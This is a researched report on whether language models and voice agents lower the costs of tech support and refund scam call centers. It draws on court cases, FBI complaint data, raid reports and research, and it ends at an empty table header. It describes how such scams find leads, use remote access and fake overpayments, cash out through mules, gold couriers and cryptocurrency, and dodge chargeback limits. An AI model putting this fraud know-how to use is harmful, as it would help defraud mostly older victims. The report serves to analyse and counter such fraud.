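# How language models change the economics of tech support and refund scams

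## How tech support and refund scams work

Tech support scams and refund scams are closely related forms of phone fraud. In a tech support scam, someone posing as a technician persuades a victim to pay or give computer access to fix a fault that does not exist. In a refund scam, a caller claims to owe the victim a refund, fakes an overpayment and asks for the difference back. Many of the call centers behind both are in India, and most of the known victims are in the United States. In October 2023, Indian federal police raided centers posing as Microsoft and Amazon support, whose scammers had also targeted people in Canada, Germany, Australia, Spain and the UK, according to Microsoft.

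Tech support and refund scams both depend on people who talk to strangers all day, and software can now write and talk too. Whether that makes the scams cheaper, bigger or more persuasive depends a good deal on how they already operate, including how much of the work is conversation.

The refund scam grew out of the tech support scam. *Tech Support Scam*, a 2016 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), described callers who told people that a repair company they had once paid was closing and owed them money. Scammers have since added stories about refunds for purchases the victim never made. People also use the phrase "refund fraud" for a different crime with different economics, in which customers cheat shops over returns. The Washington Times (2026) reported a prison sentence for a member of a refund fraud network that ran on the messaging app Telegram, targeted retailers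 and took a percentage from its customers.

### From lead to cash-out

A scam starts with a lead, a person who has called, answered or otherwise come to the scammers' notice as a possible victim. IC3's *Tech Support Fraud*, an FBI public notice, lists the usual ways of finding leads. Some scammers call strangers and tell them that their computer has a virus. Others buy search ads so that their company appears near the top of the results when someone looks for technical help. Scammers also use pop-up messages and frozen screens that warn of an infection and display a phone number. They send emails about a fake renewal or an invented charge, typically $300 to $500 according to the FBI warning covered in TechRadar's *Scammers are spoofing online refund portals to steal your data, FBI warns*.

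All of these methods except the cold call get the victim to contact the scammer. That probably saves the call center a lot of time, because a person who dials the number already partly believes the warning.

Once the two are talking, the scammer asks for remote access to the victim's computer, often through ordinary commercial software. In a tech support scam, the scammer then claims to find viruses or expired licenses and offers to fix them for a fee. In a refund scam, the scammer asks the victim to log in to online banking, moves money between the victim's accounts so that it looks like a deposit, and says the refund was too large. The victim then sends back the "excess", which is actually their own money. IC3 notes that this can happen several times.

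The scammers then cash out by moving the money to themselves in a form that is hard to reverse. This requires local people, who must be paid. In FDIC OIG's *Chinese National and Ringleader Sentenced to 12.5 Years*, a 2026 announcement from the inspector general of the US bank-deposit insurer, prosecutors describe a ring in which refund scams were among the most frequent frauds. Call centers in India told victims to return the supposed overpayment by wire or as cash in express mail. A crew in the United States collected the parcels with fake IDs. Its leader, Zhao Wang, kept 18 percent or more and sent the rest abroad in cryptocurrency. About 2,000 older people lost $27 million in around two years, or roughly $13,500 each.

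In a more recent variant, victims hand over gold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Sentenced for Helping Overseas Scammers Defraud Elderly Victims* (2026) describes couriers who traveled the country to pick up gold bars and coins, and "handlers" who took the gold and paid the couriers in cash. An 82-year-old woman in St. Louis, whose first contact was with a supposed software support team, was told that her accounts were in danger and that she should buy about $250,000 worth of gold. The courier flew in from Florida, and law enforcement agents met the courier at the victim's home.

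People who have paid once may be targeted again, because lists of past victims give scammers leads. IC3 warns that fraudulent support companies often share their customer databases, and that later callers pose as debt collectors or as officials who can recover the loss. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has received complaints about callers who claim to be from its own refund department and use the names of real employees.

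### Tech Live Connect

Tech Live Connect, a Singapore-registered company with a long court record, sold tech support through a call center in India under its American chief executive, Michael Brian Cotter. Much of what follows consists of allegations from a civil suit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Temporary Restraining Order, Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2020). Cotter later pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud banks, not to a charge of defrauding customers.

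According to the government, the scheme ran from at least 2011. A pop-up that looked like a Microsoft or Apple security alert told people that their computer had a virus. Clicking a button such as "Scan Now" produced a fake scan and more warnings, and at some point a toll-free number appeared. People who called reached the Indian center, where a worker asked for remote access, claimed to confirm the infection and offered software or a support plan for hundreds of dollars. In June 2017, one customer complained to the Better Business Bureau that after paying $250 for "lifetime service", they discovered that the company also wanted $38 for software and $9.99 a month. Some people who had already paid got more calls about new fake threats.

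Tech Live Connect also had a less conspicuous source of leads. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2023), against a payment firm called Nexway, the Justice Department described people who had downloaded a third-party program to speed up their computer and had to activate it by phoning a number that Tech Live Connect answered.

Its customers paid by card, so they could dispute the charges. When a dispute succeeds, the bank reverses the sale, which is known as a chargeback. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2026), the criminal charge against Cotter, banks and card networks typically want no more than 1 to 3 percent of a merchant's sales reversed in a month, and often close the account of a merchant who exceeds that limit. A business that sells repairs for computers with nothing wrong with them will struggle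 to stay under it.

Tech Live Connect lost several card accounts this way. The government alleged that Nexway helped it get around the problem by putting the charges through Nexway's own account, keeping 7 percent of new charges and 8 percent of recurring ones. Cotter and his associates also lowered the share of sales that were reversed by buying prepaid cards and making thousands of tiny purchases from themselves under real customers' names. They paid outside vendors more than $2.4 million for help with this between 2016 and 2020, while consumers lost about $8 million. Some of the $2.4 million presumably came back to the company as "sales", so the real cost was lower, but it still seems like a lot of money and effort to spend on keeping the ability to take cards. Cotter received 28 months in prison, the department announced in *Rhode Island Man Sentenced for Years-Long Bank Fraud Conspiracy*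 (2026).

None of that work involved talking to victims, so a cheaper way of talking to them would not have helped with it. Selling more fake repairs that way might even have made the chargeback problem worse. Payments made by wire transfer, cash, gold or cryptocurrency are harder to recover, which is probably part of why they appear so often in the newer cases.

### Openers, closers and suppliers

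In a scam call center, an opener handles first contact and screening, and a more skilled closer gets the payment. This reserves the best persuaders for the people most likely to pay, or to pay a lot. Centers follow this split to varying degrees, and in a small one the same person may do both jobs.

Recorded messages can do part of the opener's job without any AI. The U.S. Department of Justice described this in a case about a different fraud, in which a ring threatened people with invented legal trouble. Recorded messages made the first contact and told people to hold or call back, and live callers then tried to persuade them.

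Outside suppliers provide much of the rest of what a scam needs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Sentenced For International Multi-Million Dollar Tech Support Fraud Scheme* (February 2026) gives the fullest picture of them. "Publishers" made the pop-ups that froze people's screens. Hunter Mello, a broker, sold more than $20 million worth of the resulting calls to centers in India and made up to $2 million. Richard Nolan ran the platform that routed the calls, about 15 million in all, and charged a fee on each. His profit was around $2 million, or about 13 cents a call. One of the buyers, a North Carolina company called Capstone Technologies, took more than $7 million from thousands of victims. Phone companies can also be part of the chain. In 2026, two executives of a call-routing business admitted to knowingly ignoring such fraud (Rediff, 2026).

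These figures are not enough to calculate the conversion rate, the share of leads who end up paying, because the 15 million calls went to many centers and the count of victims covers only Capstone. But the gap between millions of calls and thousands of victims suggests that centers spend much of their time on people who never pay.

Specialists handle the payments. The Justice Department's *Tech-Support Takedown 2019 Fact Sheet* (2019) describes "runners", "money mules" and "payment gateways" in the United States who collected victims' payments, kept a fee and passed the rest to India. A money mule moves stolen money for scammers, in person or through a bank account. In a case against call centers whose workers impersonated government officials, the indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) also describes "domestic managers", who directed the runners and negotiated their crew's share.

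### What happens on the call

Real victims rarely record their calls, so Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues studied recordings that "scam baiters" post on YouTube. Scam baiters pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time. For *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), the researchers collected 341 transcripts, covering about 90 hours. Of these, 110 were refund scams and 63 were support scams; most of the others involved threats about the victim's social security number.

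The researchers used software to sort the scammers' remarks into 50 topics, then fitted a statistical model that treats each call as a series of hidden stages and estimates how likely one stage is to lead to another. Both refund and support scam calls went through four broad stages: a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money. The researchers' hand labels for sample calls agreed moderately to substantially with the model's. They took the regularity of the calls as evidence that the scammers were working from scripts. The openings were so uniform that a classifier could usually identify which of the main scam types a call belonged to from the scammer's first remark alone.

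The later stages were looser because scammers had to fit their instructions to the victim's circumstances. Small talk tended to come close to the request for money, possibly to build trust when it mattered most. Scammers passed some calls to a "supervisor" once the victim reached a milestone, such as installing the remote access software. Wood and colleagues suspected that this brings in more experienced scammers for the end of the call, and they thought that victims with larger bank balances were more likely to be transferred.

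The evidence that openings follow a script is fairly strong, but the evidence about the second half of these calls is weaker. Baiters try to drag calls out and derail the script, so they cause some of the looseness there. They also edit their videos and choose which ones to post, and nearly all the transcripts came from six channels. The recordings show little about how a closer handles a frightened person who really has savings to lose.

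### The scale, and what complaints leave out

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 47,794 complaints of tech and customer support fraud in 2025, with losses of $2.13 billion. Complaints fell slightly from 37,560 in 2023 to 36,002 in 2024, then rose by about a third in 2025.

The average reported loss per complaint rose from about $1,400 in 2017 to about $44,700 in 2025. The 2017 average comes from an earlier IC3 count of roughly 11,000 complaints and nearly $15 million in losses. A few enormous losses raise the recent average, and the mix of frauds in the category may have changed, but a thirtyfold rise is hard to attribute to these effects alone. It is consistent with a move from selling fake repairs to emptying savings accounts. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $1.23 billion of the 2025 losses. Gold courier scams, which use both tech support and government impersonation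 stories, led to about 725 complaints and $311.8 million in losses, or about $430,000 each. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that one tech support victim in Chicago lost more than $746,000.

These totals include only the losses that people report, and many people don't come forward. Wood and colleagues point to embarrassment, guilt and shame as reasons. Figures for Tech Live Connect give a rough idea of how much goes unreported. If a typical payment was $250 to $500, losses of $8 million between 2016 and 2020 mean roughly 16,000 to 32,000 payments. The FTC's complaint database held just over 500 complaints about the company and its websites, even counting from 2011. Some people will have paid twice or complained elsewhere, but it seems that only a few in a hundred payments led to a complaint in the database.

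IC3's categories also make refund scams hard to count. Each complaint gets a single crime type, and there is none for refund scams. Most of them probably go under tech support, which covers anyone posing as "technical or customer support/service", but a complaint could be classified differently if the caller also claimed to be a government official. The "overpayment" category is for a different scheme, in which people receive a payment and pass part of it on. Because complaints come from victims, they don't include how many calls a call center made, how many people it employed or what it spent, and they record AI only when the victim mentions it.

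### Language models and voice agents

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, translate and hold a conversation. It composes each reply from what the other person has just written rather than following a script, so it can answer an unexpected question or switch from English to German halfway through a conversation.

A voice agent uses a language model to hold a phone call. In the simplest design, speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text, the language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. Some newer systems handle sound directly. Both kinds can reply to what the caller says, unlike the recorded messages in the robocall case, which could deliver a threat but not respond.

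People often confuse voice agents with voice cloning, which copies a particular person's voice. The FBI reports cloning in "distress" scams, where the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to those scams in 2025. Cloning is much less useful to a fake technician, because the victim doesn't know what the technician should sound like.

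## Four views of what language models change

Tech support and refund scammers pay to find leads, talk to them and collect the money. Voice agents could make the talking much cheaper, but people who study fraud disagree about the effect. Some expect scams to grow enormously. OpenAI has described AI as making existing scams more efficient. Two Microsoft researchers argued long before ChatGPT that moving stolen money is the hard part, and others think AI will help targets and investigators more than scammers. Most of these people had other frauds in mind, such as romance scams or stolen bank passwords, so it is unclear how well their arguments apply to tech support and refund scams.

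### Talk is the main cost

In April 2023, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan made an early version of this argument in *LLMs and Phishing*, published in Schneier on Security. They thought that scammers already got enough replies and were limited by the labor of talking each person into paying. A scammer could use a language model to hold these conversations with thousands of people at once, at any hour and in many languages. The model's tendency to confidently make things up, a flaw in most uses, would help the scammer. Schneier and Raghavan also expected subtle, flexible scams to catch people who would never have believed an obviously silly email.

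Megan Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines the economics of a different fraud, in which someone on a marketplace site offers a free item and pockets the delivery fee. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, notes that a scam earning a few dollars at a time needs many victims, which used to mean paying many people to talk to them. Software also costs money, including for conversations that go nowhere. Automation therefore makes sense if conversations are very cheap, if most are with people who will pay, or if the payments are large enough to cover the conversations that earn nothing.

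The same reasoning applies to a call center. Suppose it pays $2 for a lead and $5 in wages to talk to that person, and that each victim brings in $400, of which $280 is left after cash-out. The center breaks even when 2.5 percent of its leads pay. If a voice agent cuts the cost of talking to 25 cents, the break-even conversion rate drops to 0.8 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how cheaper calls could raise profits and also make it worth calling leads that used to be a waste of time. A voice agent could be only a third as persuasive as a person and still cover its costs. Once talking is nearly free, though, the price of leads determines which ones are worth calling, and further savings on calls hardly matter.

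Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, made the fullest case, based partly on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. In romance baiting, scammers befriend people over weeks of text messages and then push them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Most of the staff do scripted conversation, and Gressel and colleagues see four reasons to automate it:

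- Software could do the work more cheaply than people.
- One system could keep up many conversations at once, in several languages.
- Police can raid a compound full of workers, but software has no compound.
- A model might build trust better than a worker does, and so bring in more money.

Gressel and colleagues think crime groups will copy the first competitors to raise their margins by replacing workers with language models, and that police pressure will make forced labor harder to rely on. When they did their interviews, though, the switch hadn't happened. Insiders told them that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models, and that only the most skilled people handled the final push for money. The predictions aren't entirely consistent, because they describe end-to-end automation as the eventual result but also expect people to keep handling the last stage.

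It's also unclear how much of this carries over to phone scams. A scam run over weeks of messages takes far more labor per victim than a call lasting an hour or two, so automating it could save more. But a call center also talks to many people who never pay, and a machine could take those calls.

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built voice agents that could carry out the steps of common phone scams, including logging in to a victim's account during the call. The researchers deliberately left out persuasion, which is a large part of what a call center pays its workers to do.

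INTERPOL, the international police organization, takes a similar view of fraud in general. According to its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), AI and other digital technology let criminal networks grow "exponentially with minimal investment" and make it easier for newcomers to start. INTERPOL's secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, spoke of the "industrialization of fraud" when the assessment was announced (INTERPOL, 2026). INTERPOL also put AI-enhanced fraud at 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud, but that figure comes from work on crypto scams by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, so it is weak evidence about call centers.

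INTERPOL officials have also suggested that AI makes scam centers easier to move. In *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, INTERPOL's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, asked why a gang would keep trafficking people across borders and bribing officials when it could use AI and bring in fewer people. A smaller staff would presumably also be easier to hide. Jetton had not yet seen trafficking fall, so his point was a forecast.

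### AI speeds up the old scam

OpenAI bases its view on how scammers use its own products. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the operations the company had banned that year mostly fitted AI "into existing scam playbooks", for instance to translate and write messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) makes the same point about a hacker. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to LEX 18's *Evolution not revolution*.

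The best reason to expect this to last is that the scam already works without language models. Scripts let centers use inexperienced workers, and recorded messages can make the first contact, so a language model takes over a part of the job that was already fairly cheap. A worker with ChatGPT can handle more conversations and more languages. But somebody still has to hire and manage the workers, buy the leads and collect the money, and more fluent writing doesn't help much with those tasks.

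OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to create fake personas and write to targets but still relied on indebted workers. The network also used ChatGPT for staff paperwork and kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions.

However, OpenAI can only see what people do on its own products, so it would miss a gang that automated a scam with a model it hosted itself. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that its products help criminals only modestly. There are also signs that scammers' use of models is changing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators combined their own prompting with an automated chatbot. OpenAI called this unusual.

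OpenAI's view may be closer to that of Gressel and colleagues than it looks. OpenAI described scammers' use of AI as "a scaling and efficiency tool". A tool that lets one worker do the work of three cuts the wage bill as much as a machine that replaces two of the three.

### Getting the money out is the hard part

This argument comes from research on stolen bank passwords. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, a US rule under which a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorized electronic transfer loses at most $50 and the bank has to cover the rest.

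Florêncio and Herley conclude that it must be very hard to make a transfer that nobody can reverse or trace using only an account's password. If it were easy, customers could send their savings to accounts they secretly controlled, report a theft and get the money back from the bank. Banks would lose a lot of money this way, and they don't. They can reverse the transfers that need only a password. For the ones they can't reverse, such as a cashier's check, they want the customer to appear in person, show ID and sign.

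So the thief needs a money mule. In their example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 onward. Once the victim notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief has in effect stolen $8,100 from the mule, or from the mule's bank if the mule can't pay.

Mules don't last long. The journalist Brian Krebs, who says he has interviewed more than 150 of them, found that most made a single transfer. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 bank passwords a year, and thieves probably couldn't recruit mules that fast. Prices also suggested that mules were scarcer than passwords. Sellers offered stolen passwords for 5 percent or less of the money in the accounts, which left at least 95 percent for whoever could empty them. Florêncio and Herley compare the situation to a large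 lake that drains through a narrow pipe. If thieves stole fewer passwords, the lake would shrink but the flow through the pipe would stay the same. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), they concluded that the only effective way to reduce online fraud was to make mules harder to recruit.

If money mules limit what a call center can collect, then using AI to lower the cost of talking to victims might not matter much, because the call center could not collect more money by finding more willing victims. Florêncio and Herley did not claim this, and they expressly limited their conclusions to stolen bank passwords of US consumers.

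*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) presents a newer version of the argument, about fraud rings that attack online platforms with large numbers of fake accounts. As a ring grows, its scripts and fake accounts get cheaper per unit, but its cash-out accounts do not, because each one has to pass an identity check and the ring has to recruit each mule. Higher demand may even push up the price of these accounts.

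The argument applies well to fake repairs paid for by card, because victims can dispute the charge, as happened to Tech Live Connect. It applies less well to refund scams, in which victims send wires, cash or gold themselves. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that co-own Zelle, an instant payment service. In 2023, only 12 percent of the time did those banks reimburse people who had been tricked into sending money.

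That undermines the first step of the argument. If banks rarely refund customers who made the payment themselves, they don't have to worry much about customers who fake a theft. The victim of a refund scam also does the job that a password thief needs a mule for, going to the bank in person and sending money that nobody can easily call back. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs raised a related objection at the time, pointing out that the main victims of stolen banking passwords were small and mid-size businesses, which had to bear their own losses. Many victims of phone scams also seem to bear their own losses.

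Call centers abroad still need mules in the victim's country to collect parcels and gold, but persuasion seems to have been scarcer than mules in one ring. Florêncio and Herley identified the bottleneck by who gets the larger share of the money. Zhao Wang, the leader of the ring's US parcel crew, kept 18 percent or more. If most of the rest reached the call centers, the people who found and persuaded the victims got around four fifths, whereas password sellers got a twentieth at best. However, this is only one case, and the centers had to pay for leads and staff out of their share. When victims buy and send cryptocurrency themselves, the scammers may not need a mule to receive it at all.

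Gangs recruit money mules by talking to strangers, using fake job offers and romance scams, and AI could help with this too. INTERPOL describes criminal marketplaces that sell money laundering as a service, so cashing out may get cheaper with scale. But a mule needs a real identity and usually a bank account, which a language model can't supply.

Scammers might run short of trusting victims even if they have enough money mules. Florêncio and Herley compare password theft to an overfished pond. Anyone can start, and thieves quickly copy whatever works, so more of them compete for less money as banks and the public become more careful. Cheap calls could have the same effect on phone scams if people stop believing, or even answering, unexpected callers. Schneier and Raghavan expect the opposite, because a more convincing scammer can fool more people. The recent rise in tech support complaints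 to the FBI doesn't suggest that the money is running out, although the cause of the rise is unclear.

### AI helps targets and investigators more

Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, argued that language models can help scam targets, at an event that Dreazen (2025) wrote up for the company in *Event Recap*. He said a reliable scam checker on everyone's phone would prevent far more harm than OpenAI could by catching and banning scammers. This is reasonable, because a refund scam works best on someone who deals with the caller alone, and asking a chatbot is less embarrassing than asking a daughter or a bank clerk.

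OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. This is hard to interpret because scammers can send one message to thousands of people, so a count of uses doesn't compare the harm done with the harm prevented. Someone who asks whether a text message is a scam is also already suspicious, while a person on the phone with a fake technician who controls their screen may not think to ask, or may not get the chance.

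Satyam and colleagues instead consider how language models could help investigators. In their mathematical model, AI decoys pose as victims, and the scammer has only hints from the conversation to tell whether a lead is real. After each exchange, the scammer updates an estimate of how likely the lead is to be real and decides whether to continue. A scammer who drops a real victim loses a payment. One who continues with a decoy wastes time and eventually has to reveal where to send the money, so investigators can report that account and get it shut down. Defenders also risk losing the use of a decoy once a scammer recognizes it.

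In the simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up a large enough share of leads. If decoys and scammers' ability to detect them improve at the same pace, defenders gain more than scammers. This result holds under the model's baseline assumptions, and it does not settle who would pay for enough decoys. Tech support scams might be a good target because their pop-ups display a number that a decoy could call. Refund scams would be harder to target because the scammer expects to see a real-looking computer and bank account.

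### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

Some of these views are compatible because they are about different times. OpenAI described what scammers were doing in 2025, while Gressel and colleagues mostly predicted what scammers would do later. Schneier and Raghavan expected a flood of scams first, with defenders eventually catching up.

Others are about different parts of the business. Jetton expects scam centers to need fewer "worker bees" but still need people to handle the money and coordinate the mules. The case for decoys even depends on part of Florêncio and Herley's argument, because exposing an account does little damage if the scammers can easily replace it. If voice agents make the calls, wasting their time costs the call center much less than wasting a paid worker's, so most of a decoy's value would have to come from exposing accounts.

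The main disagreement is over total losses. If the cost of talking to victims limits what call centers earn, cheaper conversations should mean more victims and more stolen money. If the difficulty of cashing out is the limit, centers should steal about as much as before with fewer workers, and the owners will keep the savings. Shrinking call centers would therefore fit both views. Data on fees would be more informative, because mules and couriers should be able to demand a larger share if conversations get cheaper and cashing out stays hard.

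The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. What do the centers use now? If OpenAI is right, it's mostly human workers who use AI to write and translate. Calls in which software talks to victims unattended would count against that.
2. What does labor cost? Heiding, a phishing researcher, judged that a worker in the Philippines on $2 an hour was still more profitable than an AI voice, but expected that to change. Forced labor may be cheaper still.
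3. Can a machine persuade people to pay? If it can only handle first contact, it will save money on openers, and centers will still depend on their closers.
4. Who gets the calls? Cheap talk could reach people who were not worth a worker's time, or who speak a language the center didn't cover. It could also just mean more calls to the people scammers already target.
5. Do countermeasures raise scammers' costs faster than AI lowers them? A bank that delays a large transfer makes cash-out harder no matter who is doing the talking, while a filter that looks for clumsy wording may stop working once a language model writes the messages.

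## What scam call centers are known to use

The clearest evidence of AI use in a tech support scam is for behind-the-scenes work, such as making and translating pop-ups. There is much less evidence of software talking to victims. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no solid police, court or press accounts of tech support or refund scams using voice agents or software that changes scammers' accents.

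Some centers may use both anyway. Police raids find the centers that still have a room full of workers, cases often reach court years after the calls, and victims can only report what they notice. Much of the cited evidence comes from other frauds or shows only that a tool was on sale.

### The network that targeted Japan

On May 28, 2025, India's federal police, the Central Bureau of Investigation, raided 19 sites across Delhi, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh. They arrested six people and closed two call centers whose workers had posed as Microsoft and Apple staff to defraud people in Japan. The scam affected about 200 people, roughly 90 percent of them over 50, according to Microsoft's account of the case, *Cross-border collaboration*.

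The Week's *Tech support scam CBI busts illegal call centres cheating Japanese citizens* (2025) reports that the police complaint covered four incidents between April and July 2024, each of which began with a pop-up virus warning. In one, a man in Hyogo Prefecture gave the scammers access to his computer. They got his banking passwords, took more than 20 million yen (about $130,000) and converted it to cryptocurrency. The other three incidents together involved gift cards worth 330,000 yen, so the Hyogo man's loss was about 98 percent of the money in the complaint.

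The investigation started when the Japan Cybercrime Control Center, a nonprofit, gave Microsoft details of the pop-ups. Microsoft traced the people behind them and alerted the police in both countries. It found a supply chain around the call centers, made up of people who built pop-ups, pushed pages up the search results, generated leads, processed payments and supplied staff. Microsoft says the people in this supply chain used generative AI to identify potential victims, automate the making of pop-ups, and translate for Japanese targets. OpenAI has described similar uses by scammers it banned.

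Microsoft's list does not include AI making the calls, and the police complaint suggests that people made them. The callers spoke "unnatural and non-fluent" Japanese, with Hindi chatter in the background, and the calls came from Indian phone codes. A voice agent would probably have spoken better Japanese, without the background chatter. The CBI also seized call scripts and software for faking phone numbers, both ordinary equipment for a call center staffed by people, according to Moneylife's *CBI, Japan Police Bust Tech Support Call Centre Scam Targeting Japanese Nationals* (2025).

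The network seems to have used AI to overcome the language barrier in writing but not in speech. Perhaps voice agents were not good enough in 2024, or the owners already had the workers. Halting Japanese may also have been good enough, since some victims paid.

This is the best case on record because it is definitely a tech support scam and Microsoft and two police forces worked on it. The claim about AI is weaker, because Microsoft makes it in one sentence without explaining how it knows or how much of the work AI did. The phrase "identify potential victims" could mean anything from sorting a list of phone numbers to choosing where to advertise. Neither the CBI's statement nor the police complaint, as reported in the press, mentions AI. The complaint traces 94 malicious web addresses, all active between July and December 2024, to a single device. Automation could explain that many addresses,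 but so could one person repeatedly copying the same page.

More detail may come out in court. In what appears to be the same case, the Delhi High Court considered bail in February 2026 for a man accused of co-owning a call center that cheated Japanese victims. He says he is innocent. Police arrested him in July 2025 and filed charges that September, when his alleged partner had not been caught.

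This evidence doesn't show that AI caused an earlier surge in Japan. Trend Micro's *実例にみる、法人も注意すべきサポート詐欺の攻撃手法* (2023), a security firm's guide for companies, reports that inquiries about support scams to the firm's help desk rose from 755 in the second half of 2022 to 2,035 in the first half of 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but a few gangs deciding to target Japan could have had the same effect, and Microsoft's findings concern a network that was active in 2024.

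### What later raids turned up

In July 2025 the CBI raided FirstIdea, a call center in Noida, near Delhi, that had allegedly cheated people in the UK of more than £390,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the CBI timed the raid to the victims' time zones and caught scam calls in progress. The UK's National Crime Agency, which worked on the case, said the scammers used fake caller IDs and internet calls routed through servers in several countries. These tools are more ordinary than AI, which the CBI's phrase "advanced calling infrastructure" might suggest.

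On September 21, 2026, Delhi police arrested 11 people at a call center in the Pitampura area that had allegedly taken about 1 billion rupees ($10.5 million) from people in the US. *Delhi call centre duping US victims of around Rs 100 cr busted* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that victims called a toll-free number in a pop-up, an internet calling app passed the calls to the center, and workers there followed scripts. Police seized 29 laptops and 25 phones. The scammers also frightened victims with forged letters from the FBI. Someone could write such a letter with a language model or by copying an old one.

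Nine days later, police in Kolkata arrested 24 people who had posed as Amazon and Apple support. Prokerala's *Bengal* (2026) reports that police found written scripts, and that one group of workers talked to victims while another handled the money. Police also found 53 desktop computers, more than twice the number of people arrested, probably because some workers were on another shift or some desks were empty.

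Smaller raids fit the pattern:

- Sayyed, in *Thane Crime Branch Busts Fake McAfee Call Centre In Mumbra*, described a fake antivirus help desk where police detained ten people in June.
- The CBI arrested four people in August over fake Microsoft support centers in Punjab and Delhi, according to Free Press Journal's *CBI Busts Alleged International Tech-Support Fraud Syndicate*. The group allegedly extorted cryptocurrency from Americans.
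- Assainar, in *Navi Mumbai Police Bust Fake Call Centre Targeting US Citizens*, listed 255 SIM cards and the equipment to route calls through them.
- In October, police in Jaipur arrested ten people at one fake Apple support center and 14 at another. The reports are Rediff's *How Jaipur Call Centre Cheated US Citizens* (2026) and Godha, in *Jaipur Police Bust Fake Apple Support Call Centre Targeting US Citizens*.
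- In November, police arrested seven people in a bungalow in Palghar, Maharashtra. They had allegedly told Americans that their devices had viruses and got them to buy gift cards, according to Rediff's *How Palghar Police Busted A Fake Call Centre Duping US Citizens* (2026).

The published summaries of these raids don't mention AI. The newest raid, on a loan fraud center in Hyderabad, is further evidence that owners still want human callers. Police arrested 29 people, and Hindustan Times' *Fake international call centre busted in Hyderabad* (2026) reported that the two main suspects had hired unemployed young people from three states and given them phones and laptops. Hiring that many people would be odd if software could do the job well for less, although the owners may just have been slow to switch.

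All this is decent evidence that staffed centers are still common, but it is little evidence of how many automated ones exist, since those would be harder to find. Police statements made a day or two after a raid may also miss software. If a worker used a chatbot in a browser tab, police would not know until someone examined the seized laptops.

Court records are more thorough, but they describe older conduct. The American Bazaar covered the case against the two call-routing executives who admitted in 2026 to ignoring fraud among their customers. Their conduct ran from 2017 to April 2022. They also operated a call center in Tunisia, where some employees allegedly ran tech support scams, and it closed in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

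### Where police did find AI

Police and prosecutors tend to mention AI when they find it in other frauds, so the fact that they haven't mentioned it in tech support cases is some evidence that it may be less common there. In November 2026, ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) covered US charges over a fraud that cost companies nearly $130 million. Greek police said in September that a gang had cloned the voices of victims' relatives and taken more than €1 million, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported a similar scam using an official's voice. In all three cases the scammers imitated particular people, which a fake technician doesn't need to do.

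A romance fraud case in Taiwan involved a tool closer to what a scam call center might want. On September 2, 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a fraud that had run since 2022 and taken at least NT$900 million. According to Bhatia, writing for a company that sells deepfake detection, the ring employed a software engineer to build a voice changer and trained it on the voices of 22 of its female employees. Male workers then posed as fictitious young women in live conversations with victims.

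The software changed the worker's voice but did not replace the worker. Changing an accent during a call is a similar task, so the case suggests that a well-funded gang could do it, but it doesn't show that any tech support scammer has. The only specific claim of accent-changing software in a phone scam seems to be an anecdote in the Frank on Fraud blog post *AI Masking Tool Could Hide Impersonation Scams*. A man lost $3,000 to a caller with an American accent who claimed to work for his bank but turned out to be in India. This was a bank impersonation scam, not a tech support scam, and the accent is weak evidence of software because some people in India have American accents.

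Police in Istanbul came closest to describing an AI call center. In July 2026, Turkish authorities, working with Czech officials, broke up a center that used "AI-supported software" to defraud people in Czechia and elsewhere in Europe, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Fraud Network in Istanbul Targeting Europeans Dismantled* (2026). The callers posed as police, prosecutors, soldiers and bank officials. The OECD entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage, and neither it nor the entry in the AI Incident Database explains what the software did. The software might have dialed numbers, translated speech or held conversations. Investigators found 80 foreign suspects at the center, so people were presumably still doing much of the talking.

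### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. Of the 47,794 tech support complaints it received that year, 574 were AI-related, or 1.2 percent. They accounted for $19.5 million of the $2.13 billion in reported tech support losses, or 0.9 percent. The table compares these shares with the FBI's figures for other frauds.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
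|---|---|---|---|
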